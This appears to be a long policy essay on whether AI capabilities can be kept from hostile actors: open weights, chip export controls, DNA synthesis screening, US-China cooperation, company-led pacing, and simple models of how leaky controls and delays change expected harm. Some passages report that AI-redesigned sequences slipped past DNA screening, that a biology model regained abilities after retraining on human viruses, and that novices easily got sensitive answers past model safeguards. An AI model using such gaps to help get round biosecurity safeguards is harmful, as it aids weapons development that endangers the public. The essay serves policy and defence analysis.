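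AI can also make screening less reliable. Companies mostly compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, so a redesigned sequence that does the same thing as a listed one may not match. In one case, researchers found this gap before attackers did. They used open-source protein-design software to produce variants that screening tools did not reliably catch, and then patched the gap.

Controls on specialized biological models mainly stop people who couldn't retrain the models. The developers of Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses, and it became modestly good at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity. A novice would struggle to retrain a model this way, but a trained group might not. The review by Chan and colleagues also cites a survey of 57 leading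 biological tools, in which 61.5% of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Steph Guerra, who led the RAND study, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that scientists should get tiered access to the data most open to misuse.

Neither account bans nor DNA screening does much to stop insiders. A virologist who turns to terrorism may already have a laboratory, a verified account and a good reason to order the materials.

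### How much a model helps a novice

Keeping models from individuals achieves little if the models wouldn't have helped them. The largest public test in a real laboratory found no clear benefit from using models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

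Three of the tasks formed the core of that process: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The groups differed most in growing cells, where 68.8% of those with models succeeded and 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

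With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a pooled estimate made after seeing the results, they found that models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from mid-2025 models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Participants also had a stocked laboratory, so the trial didn't test whether a model could help someone set one up.

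Models helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those using models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The models often did better on their own, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, which suggests that account controls were weak in 2025.

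One explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing lab work and can't easily get from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks and suggest that bad advice was also to blame. The original records suggested that 56 people with access to models had requested the right pieces of DNA and that only 12 of them, or 21%, had assembled the pieces correctly. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 made their last attempt with the right pieces and a suitable method. The success rate at the hands-on step could therefore have been as high as 41%.

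Choosing the pieces is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Both publications come from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, and neither reports a new trial of novices in a laboratory.

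Developers' judgments of their models have become more worrying. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. MCNAIR, which reviewed the judgment on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new tests and commission independent assessments.

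Novices can't simply buy access to Mythos 5.1, and the version on general sale, Fable 5.1, has safeguards against biological misuse. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, matches Fable 5.1 on an index of general ability. That index doesn't measure laboratory biology, so the open model may be much weaker in that field. If it isn't, novices can already get the help that Anthropic withholds from them.

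This evidence is hard to turn into a probability of attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The top of the estimated range for mid-2025 models is about half that benefit, but models have improved a great deal since then.

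### A few companies supply everyone

When a company in one country publishes a model's weights, every actor in the table can get them at once. A terrorist group doesn't need to smuggle chips, steal from Anthropic or find a sympathetic government if Moonshot or Z.ai has put a good enough model on the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about publication than about theft by a superpower because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon.

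Nobody can monitor how people use a published model, so *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) suggests a global tax on AI products that rises with the danger each one poses. The tax is meant to encourage developers to restrict access to the most dangerous models. Governments would have to agree on how to measure the danger, and if only some of them collected the tax, developers elsewhere would have an advantage.

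Very few companies can publish a leading model, which is the best reason to think that keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors might work. If China and the United States both required these companies to hold back models that failed a biosecurity test, a terrorist would have to wait for a developer somewhere else to catch up. If only one country did, the terrorist could use a model from the other.

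Chip controls therefore also affect the person with eight chips, though only indirectly. If a shortage of computing power delays Moonshot's next model, everyone who plans to download it has to wait longer too.

### Could the United States and China cooperate?

Rivals have often cooperated to keep weapons from third parties. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China to limit the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical arms out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American Nunn–Lugar program helped Russia secure enriched uranium and chemical weapons that anyone might otherwise have obtained. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China has a similar interest in guarding its AI chips.

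Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Kyle Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes three joint steps that draw on it. The United States and China could agree on safety guidelines for AI models, so that attackers can't choose whichever country's models are less restricted. They could share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts. They could also set up a hotline, in case a terrorist group attacks one country and makes it look as if the other did it.

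Participants from both countries support the idea, with reservations. Qi Haotian would begin with narrow measures, such as each country separately adopting safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions. Zheng Lefeng doubts that two countries are enough, because attackers would move to the least regulated system anywhere. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings notes that laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than nuclear plants, and that governments have struggled to find a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

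Kyle Chan does not propose limits on publishing model weights, and without them the safety guidelines would do little about open models. Such limits would at least avoid O'Hanlon's problem, because it doesn't take an inspector to find out whether a company has put a model on the internet. Inspectors might still have to check that the company had tested the model honestly.

The United States and China have made limited progress toward cooperating on AI. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. Later that year, in Lima, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng reports that the presidents' 2025 meeting in Busan produced a call for more cooperation on AI. In 2026, new American limits on renting chips abroad and the dispute over distillation worked against cooperation.

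These conflicts don't rule out an agreement about terrorists, since the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nonproliferation while aiming missiles at each other. But neither superpower had to give up a commercial product to keep other countries from getting the bomb. An AI agreement would require the United States to ask China to restrain companies that compete by publishing model weights, while also denying those companies chips. China would accept more readily if the request covered only biology, where an escaped pathogen would threaten both countries, and if American companies faced the same rule.

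Pan and Cheng note that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already requires every state to adopt and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors. They want governments to affirm that this duty extends to AI. It is unclear whether the duty would require a government to stop a company from publishing model weights, an issue that did not arise when the resolution was drafted.

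### For whom control fails

The claim that control is infeasible is strongest for organized crime. A criminal group that hacks for money already has the skill, needs no materials and can afford the servers. The restriction on Mythos Preview kept comparable hacking ability from such groups for perhaps five to seven months, but they can now download a model that has it, and export rules and account bans can't reverse that.

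The case against controls is weakest for a smaller state that wants its own frontier program. Such a state can download other people's models, but to train a leading one it would need tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. Despite the controls, China, a much richer country, has strong models a few months behind the best and about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Controls, then, don't keep a major power from getting any particular capability, but they limit fairly well how much computing power it can put behind one.

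Lone individuals and terrorist groups that want a biological weapon are between these extremes. Developers can keep a closed model from most of them, but only until somebody publishes an equally capable one. After that, the remaining obstacles are the difficulty of the laboratory work and of getting the materials. The laboratory work is becoming easier as models improve, so prevention depends more on the companies that sell DNA.

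## Technical, political and self-inflicted reasons for failure

Criminals can now download models that hack about as well as Claude Mythos Preview because Z.ai and Moonshot published their models' weights. One way to sort failures like this is to ask whether the control would have worked if every government and company able to impose it had wanted it to. If it would still have failed, the reason is technical. If it would have worked, the failure is political when success required an agreement that nobody could get, and self-inflicted when a single government or company could have kept the control in place.

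A self-inflicted failure can result from a good decision. The American government chose to allow exports of strong encryption in 2000, and online commerce benefited.

### The eight cases

| Case | Main reason | If those able to impose the control had wanted it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Political; self-inflicted for each developer | A handful of companies could have kept their weights private, but getting all of them to do so would have taken an agreement between the United States and China. |
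| Falling training costs | Technical | Better algorithms and chips would have kept making each capability cheaper unless governments had stopped most AI research. |
| Distillation | Technical, partly political | Rivals can train on the answers of any model on general sale, though sellers acting together could have slowed them down. |
| Chip export controls | Self-inflicted, partly technical | Washington could have kept rules that it dropped, restricted rentals sooner and paid for more inspectors, but some smuggling would have continued. |
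| Mythos Preview | Political | Anthropic kept its restriction in place but had no say over developers that published comparable models. |
| Licensing | Political, partly self-inflicted | Congress could have created a licensing agency at any time since 2023. |
| Nuclear weapons | Political | Most of the new nuclear powers never joined the treaty, and the United States tolerated some of their programs. |
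| Encryption | Technical for determined users; self-inflicted for everyone else | PGP would have spread anyway, but officials could have kept strong encryption out of ordinary browsers for longer. |

Falling costs are the only purely technical reason for failure, but they limit how long any attempt can keep a fixed AI capability from spreading. If a capability first cost $100 million, a group with $1 million can afford it about 26 months later. Decisions to publish model weights have shortened that wait by 16 to 23 months.

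The chip controls are hard to classify. The leaks through legal sales and rentals were self-inflicted, but nobody has seen how much smuggling would continue under properly funded enforcement. If most of it would continue, technical reasons matter more than the table suggests.

A government can reverse a self-inflicted failure, as BIS partly did when it imposed a license requirement on Malaysia after dropping the planned caps. But it can't recover any chips that went on to China in the meantime.

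Licensing proposals failed for different reasons. The agency proposed in 2023 needed a majority in Congress, so its failure was political. The export license for model weights was already an official rule, and the Trump administration dropped it when it could have enforced it, so that failure was self-inflicted. Dropping the rule was still a choice despite pressure from lobbyists, because elected governments face such pressure on almost every decision.

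### When "others will build it anyway" is true

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force above zero as overwhelming. Grace describes them as assuming that a rule is worthless if it won't stop every dangerous project, and that a delay doesn't count unless it can last forever. Grace admits that this description may be unfair, but it fits the infeasibility argument well.

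The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the idea more carefully in his technological completion conjecture. He proposes that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This may be true, but "eventually" could mean two years or two hundred, so someone can accept the conjecture and still seek a two-year delay.

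A company that expects others to build a dangerous system anyway is predicting what its rivals will do, and they may be making the same prediction about it. Grace models this as a game between two developers. Building a very powerful AI costs one unit. If only one developer builds it and nothing goes wrong, that developer takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds it, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each of them ten. The average results are:

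| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: −1 |
| **A builds** | A: −1, B: −10 | A: −6, B: −6 |

Each developer does best by copying the other. Suppose A thinks that B will build with probability *p*. Building is worth −1 − 5*p* to A and holding back is worth −10*p*, so A does better by building if *p* is above 20%. If each developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will build, both will build. Each gets −6, when both could have had 0 by holding back, and each will think it was right to be suspicious.

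With the same payoffs, the belief that "they will build it anyway" affects the outcome only when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. In that range, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the other developer does, so the belief is accurate, and above 90%, building is never the better choice.

Grace made up the numbers, and the harm from human extinction would be far more than ten times the expense of a research program. If each developer lost a hundred units in a disaster instead of ten, the outcome would depend on the developers' expectations whenever the chance of disaster was between about 8% and 90%. Restraint also requires the developers to believe in the danger, because two companies that both consider disaster unlikely will race even if they are wrong.

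The chance that some rival will build the system also rises with the number of rivals. If each has an independent 5% chance of building it, the chance that at least one will is 19% with four rivals and 23% with five. Cheaper training adds rivals, so a forecast that someone will build the system may be accurate when thirty companies can build it, even if it was merely self-fulfilling when only three could.

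Companies would race in either situation, so watching them race doesn't reveal which one they are in. A more useful question is whether a rival would stop if it could see that everyone else had stopped. Grace notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining its developers, China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down.

Even if a rival is certain to race, racing may not be a developer's best response. In one of Grace's models, full investment in safety cuts a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, but half of the safety work also benefits the rival. Under the assumptions Grace chose, the developer should still put everything into safety, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe one of its own, though the answer reverses under other assumptions.

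The incentives for publishing weights are different, because the publisher gains users and bears little of the harm if a terrorist uses the model. A Chinese developer that expects someone else to publish a similar model soon is usually right, so withholding its own would achieve little. This is much less true for the Chinese government, which could restrain all its developers at once. A government can also change a single company's incentives, for instance by making publishers liable for damage.

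Controls can fail because officials expect them to. If officials expect smugglers to succeed and therefore hire few inspectors, smugglers will succeed more often. If they approve chip sales to China because they expect it to get the chips anyway, China will get them. Afterward, both outcomes look like evidence that control was impossible. If President Johnson's advisers had accepted Eisenhower's view that nuclear weapons would inevitably spread, the United States might have put less effort into stopping them, and Eisenhower's forecast might look more accurate today.

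### Technologies that societies declined to pursue

Societies do not always pursue a profitable technology, even when the incentives are strong. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would have fallen mostly on other people.

One proposal for cooling the planet is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A large country could gain at least tens of billions a year by mid-century, so it could profit by acting alone. But most climate scientists oppose the research, which makes it hard to fund, and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. Without experiments, no government knows whether the risks are acceptable.

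Another case is nuclear power, where AI Impacts estimates that some countries have given up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Accidents helped local opposition grow into national movements. The third case is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. AI Impacts thinks using them against Covid-19 could have saved 100,000 to a million lives.

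Grace adds the example of human cloning, which hardly anyone pursues anywhere, though no global agreement brought this about. Different governments adopted similar rules because they had similar worries. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Critics dispute both the examples and their relevance. One reader of AI Impacts' *What we’ve learned so far from our Technological Temptations project* objected to its claim about challenge trials and found its other arguments harder to accept as a result. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that politicians will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power because it pays off much sooner. A company can train and sell a model within a year and may break even a few years later. The commenter thinks accidents could still turn the public against AI.

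The point about speed is a good one, and AI companies' revenue has made it stronger. AI Impacts also looked for cases of restraint, so its list can't show how often restraint works. It does show that restraint sometimes holds despite a large economic incentive, including in countries that compete with each other.

The examples fit the training of frontier models better than they fit open weights. A reactor needs a site, a builder and years of permits, and opponents can intervene at any stage. Training a frontier model similarly requires a large data center. But anyone can download open weights, so these examples offer little reason to think that a society can give up a technology that people already have on their own computers.

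### Restraint by the leading companies

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They wrote that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that a joint slowdown would need.

The chief executives took up the idea in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside companies, then agreeing on limits among democratic countries, then holding talks with authoritarian governments. He noted that some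 forms of cooperation between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably.

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). In the announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei called this a very substantial delay. He wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models.

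The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers that a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use the improvements in January.

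The waiting period does more, if Anthropic keeps to it.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all office work |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
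| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | 3.5 to 5 months | Automation of nearly all office work |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It estimates that a 14-day wait would cause a 37-day delay. Even a 60-day wait would fall well short of the year or two of delay that Amodei wants, because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the same model of how AI research speeds itself up, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right.

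Six weeks may still be worth more than three days if Anthropic uses them well. Better security for the weights would make theft harder, no matter when the next model arrives. But the mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near a cliff, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likened the wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

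OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind, and says that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Yet in the same proposal, it credits competition with driving progress and preventing any one company from becoming too powerful.

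In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly raises two separate objections to stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". If he would oppose a pause even if everyone could agree to one, the difficulty of getting agreement isn't what stops him. He also leads one of the few companies whose participation a pause would need, so his forecast that a pause can't happen makes one less likely. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

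Others doubt that companies should set the pace at all. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when guided by the company that is winning. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety by building the best models pushes its rivals to build faster as well as more carefully.

Competition doesn't make restraint impossible, since two leading companies have accepted some to their own disadvantage, though only a little so far. In 2022 Grace guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. By late 2026 several of these leaders said they were convinced, but the most concrete results were delays of days or weeks.

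### Planning around political obstacles

A head of security who has to protect a hospital next year might find all this irrelevant, because they can't persuade Moonshot to withhold its next model or get a bill through Congress. For them, a political obstacle is as hard to remove as a technical one, and it would be a mistake to plan as if it will disappear.

Political obstacles can also outlast technical ones. India, Israel and Pakistan have stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century. Over a similar period, RSA encryption went from being impractical on slow computers to running on every phone.

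Slowing AI also faces opposition. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like the benefits of research. He also thought that trying to regulate would turn AI researchers against people who worry about safety. A Washington Free Beacon editorial, *Hey Dario* (2026), called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country when he urged slower progress.

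Waiting for political will uses up time that defenders need. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably be able to replace the human researchers at a leading AI company in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Such forecasts have wide margins of error, but the independent audits required by Illinois don't begin until 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Defenders who put off patching hospital computers or screening DNA orders in the hope of a treaty will lack those protections if the treaty never comes.

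This argument is strong for the hospital, which should assume that criminals will soon have the capabilities of the best open model. It is much weaker for a senator or the head of an AI company, because their own decisions are part of the obstacle. For example, a senator who votes against a testing law because they expect it to fail makes it more likely to fail.

Longer-term planners also need to allow for rapid political change. The American government became willing to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 almost overnight, but it had no published test for deciding which models were dangerous. Such a test takes years of research to build, and that research can begin before a majority supports using the test.

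## Expected harm when controls leak

Most controls on AI fail only in part, so some people get the capability anyway and the rest get it later. The value of a leaky control depends on how many dangerous people still get the capability, whether society can recover from the harm, and what defenders do with the extra time. A simple model shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

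### How many actors have the capability

Suppose N hostile actors have a capability, and each has the same chance p of causing an irreversible catastrophe in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a catastrophe that year is

R = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For harm that society can recover from, such as a ransomware attack on a hospital, the number of attacks matters more than whether there is at least one. The expected number is N × p. With p = 0.001:

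| Hostile actors with the capability | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected successes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 100 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |

A control with 10% leakage leaves a tenth as many actors with the capability, which moves the world down one row. If 1,000 actors would otherwise have the capability, the control cuts the chance of catastrophe from 63% to 9.5%. If 100,000 would have it, the control prevents 90 successful attacks a year but leaves at least one practically certain. Such a control is very valuable against ransomware, where each prevented attack reduces the harm, but nearly worthless against extinction, where a single success is enough.

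A yearly figure doesn't show how soon a catastrophe is likely to come. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) applies the same formula over many years and finds that the median time until catastrophe is about 0.7/(N × p) years. Cutting the number of actors tenfold therefore makes that time ten times as long. With p = 0.001, the median is 25 days for 10,000 actors, eight months for 1,000 and seven years for 100. The extra time matters if people use it to make the world safer.

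To gauge how large N could become, Sotos counted almost 1.6 million author names on scientific papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 of them appeared on five or more papers. These people can't end civilization, but a new technique might give some of them the means. If 10,000 people had the means and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using it each year, the risk that someone would use it would reach 1% in about ten years. The model's main weakness is that nobody knows how to measure each person's chance.

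The number of actors also grows as costs fall. If it doubled every year, the seven-year median for 100 actors would shrink to about two and a half years. A control that stopped this growth would then be valuable even if no actor lost the capability.

Expert forecasts put the biological risk far below the top rows of the table. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Such forecasts are partly guesswork, and most participants in a later Forecasting Research Institute study slightly lowered theirs after seeing the results of a laboratory trial.

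At risks this small, the chance of a catastrophe is almost proportional to the number of actors with access to the AI. If all actors were equally dangerous, keeping AI from 90% of them would remove about 90% of the added risk, leaving a total risk of 0.42%. Leaky control looks worthless only if the risk is much higher than these forecasters expected.

### How long the delay lasts

Suppose defenders start work when they foresee a capability, and the yearly harm it could do then falls as e^(−t/T), where t is the number of years since they started. T is larger when they work more slowly. After T years, the yearly harm the capability could do is 63% lower than when they started.

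If the capability spreads immediately and would at first do harm H a year, the total over all future years is H × T. If a control holds it back for d years, society skips the worst part of the curve, and the total is H × T × e^(−d/T). The delay therefore cuts total harm by

1 − e^(−d/T)

| T | Two-month delay | Six-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 28% | 63% | 98% |
| 2 years | 8% | 22% | 63% |
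| 10 years | 2% | 5% | 18% |

The restriction on Mythos Preview gained roughly six months. A browser maker that can send a fix to every user overnight might belong in the top row, and a hospital with equipment it can't switch off might belong in the bottom row.

Leakage reduces the delay's benefit in proportion to the share of actors who get the capability early. If a tenth of them get it at once and the rest wait six months, the delay cuts total harm by 20% instead of 22%. If half get it at once, the delay still cuts total harm by 11%.

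For an irreversible catastrophe, the effect of the same delay has to be expressed as a change in probability. If the expected number of catastrophes is x, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−x). With 1,000 actors, p = 0.001 and T = 2 years, a six-month delay lowers this chance from 86% to 79%. With 100 actors, it lowers the chance from 18% to 14%. Delay therefore reduces the risk proportionally more when there are fewer actors.

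All this assumes that defenses improve before the capability spreads. Bernardi and colleagues distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates a risk, from reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears. If a water company does nothing until criminals attack it, it starts adapting only after the control has failed, so the delay postpones the harm without reducing it. Delay also only postpones any harm that defenses can't reduce. In both cases, potential victims still gain some extra time.

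Waiting can even add risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. It separates two sources of this risk. Having a model of a given ability in the world adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each advance. Slower progress means more months of exposure on the way to the same ability, so waiting increases the total risk unless safety research makes those months or the next advance less dangerous.

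People can also improve a model after it leaks, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out. Suppose their improvements raise the yearly harm at a continuous rate of 25% a year from the day of the leak, while defenses with T = 2 years reduce it. Total harm is then twice as large as it would be without the improvements. A six-month delay still prevents 22% of the total, so it also prevents twice as much harm.

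### When control slows hardening

A control might make defenders complacent or take money that would have gone to them. If it raises T, total harm can be higher than with no control.

With T = 2 years, a six-month delay cuts total harm by 22%. If the control also slows hardening, raising T by less than a quarter, to about 2.45 years, cancels that reduction.

| T without the control | T at which a six-month delay gains nothing | Slowdown |
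|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10.6 months | 76% |
| 2 years | 2.45 years | 23% |
| 10 years | 10.5 years | 5% |

The argument that controls crowd out hardening is therefore strongest where hardening is slowest. If hospitals need ten years to replace their equipment, a control that distracts them even slightly from that work does more harm than good.

The table assumes that the slowdown is permanent, as with a budget cut that is never reversed. A few months of complacency would be much less serious. If defenders relax only while the control lasts and then return to their normal pace, they still start the dangerous period better prepared than if there had been no delay. In the two-year case, the reduction in harm falls from 22% to 18%.

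Control can also speed up hardening. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly give the software maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, cite economic research showing why a deadline can work better than either immediate publication or secrecy: it gives the company time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. A restriction on an AI model might have the same effect if defenders know roughly when it will end, but an open-ended one gives them less reason to hurry.

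### Is nonproliferation brittle?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle and warn that the damage will be "that much greater when the dam eventually breaks". They worry that the control might fail without warning and, separately, that its failure might leave society worse off than if the control had never existed.

In this model, a control that could fail without warning still prevents most of the harm that a control with a fixed lifetime of the same average length would prevent. If a control is equally likely to collapse on any day and lasts m years on average, it cuts total harm by an average of m/(m + T). With m = 6 months and T = 2 years, the cut is 20%, compared with 22% for a control certain to last exactly six months. With T = 6 months, the cut is 50%, compared with 63%.

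The model doesn't support the second worry either, as long as T stays the same. When the control fails, yearly harm jumps from zero to the level it would have had on that date anyway. The jump is alarming, but society has avoided all the harm that would have come earlier. The control makes things worse only if it slowed hardening by more than the break-even amounts above.

A leaky control might increase expected harm if defenders learn mainly from being attacked. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies later responded with better browsers, automated testing and faster patching. A control that prevented such attacks might also have prevented defenders from learning these lessons, and the first serious attack would then have come from more capable attackers. This worry is plausible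 for hacking, but it is a much weaker argument for allowing early biological attacks, because the first one might kill a great many people.

Brittleness is also a real problem for defenses that do nothing until they are finished. Half a vaccine protects nobody. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance that selected defenders finish before attackers get a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and publication comes after τ years, that chance is

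μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would work only about 11% of the time, because attackers usually finish first. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, a one-year head start works 70% of the time.

The brittleness objection is a sound argument against relying on control alone, or on a control that permanently displaces hardening, but it doesn't show that a temporary, leaky control is worse than none.

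### Who gets through

The model so far assumes that all actors are equally dangerous, but the people who get past a control are usually the most capable. Suppose that among 1,000 actors, ten skilled groups each have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the other 990 actors each have a 0.05% chance. The total risk is about 63%. A control that stops 90% of the skilled groups and 90% of the other actors lowers it to about 10%. A control that stops 900 of the unskilled actors and none of the skilled groups lowers it only to 43%, although the leakage is 10% in both cases. Sotos considers the extreme case, in which one actor is certain to succeed and the number of others makes no difference.

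Whether a few skilled actors or many unskilled ones pose the greater danger depends partly on how hard the attack is. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a series of steps, each of which an actor might fail. Skilled actors pose the greater danger when there are many steps, but unskilled actors can surpass them when there are fewer, because unskilled actors are so much more numerous.

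Halving the number of steps in an attack can shift most of the successes from strong actors to weak ones. Suppose ten strong actors succeed at each step 90% of the time and 10,000 weak ones succeed 30% of the time. If they all try a ten-step attack, about 3.5 strong actors and 0.06 weak ones succeed on average. If the attack has only five steps, about six strong actors and 24 weak ones succeed.

More of the danger comes from people whom access controls can stop if AI removes steps from an attack. If the attack still takes many difficult steps, most of the danger comes from states and skilled groups that can get around those controls. Measuring leakage by the number of people who get past the controls then makes them look more effective than they are.

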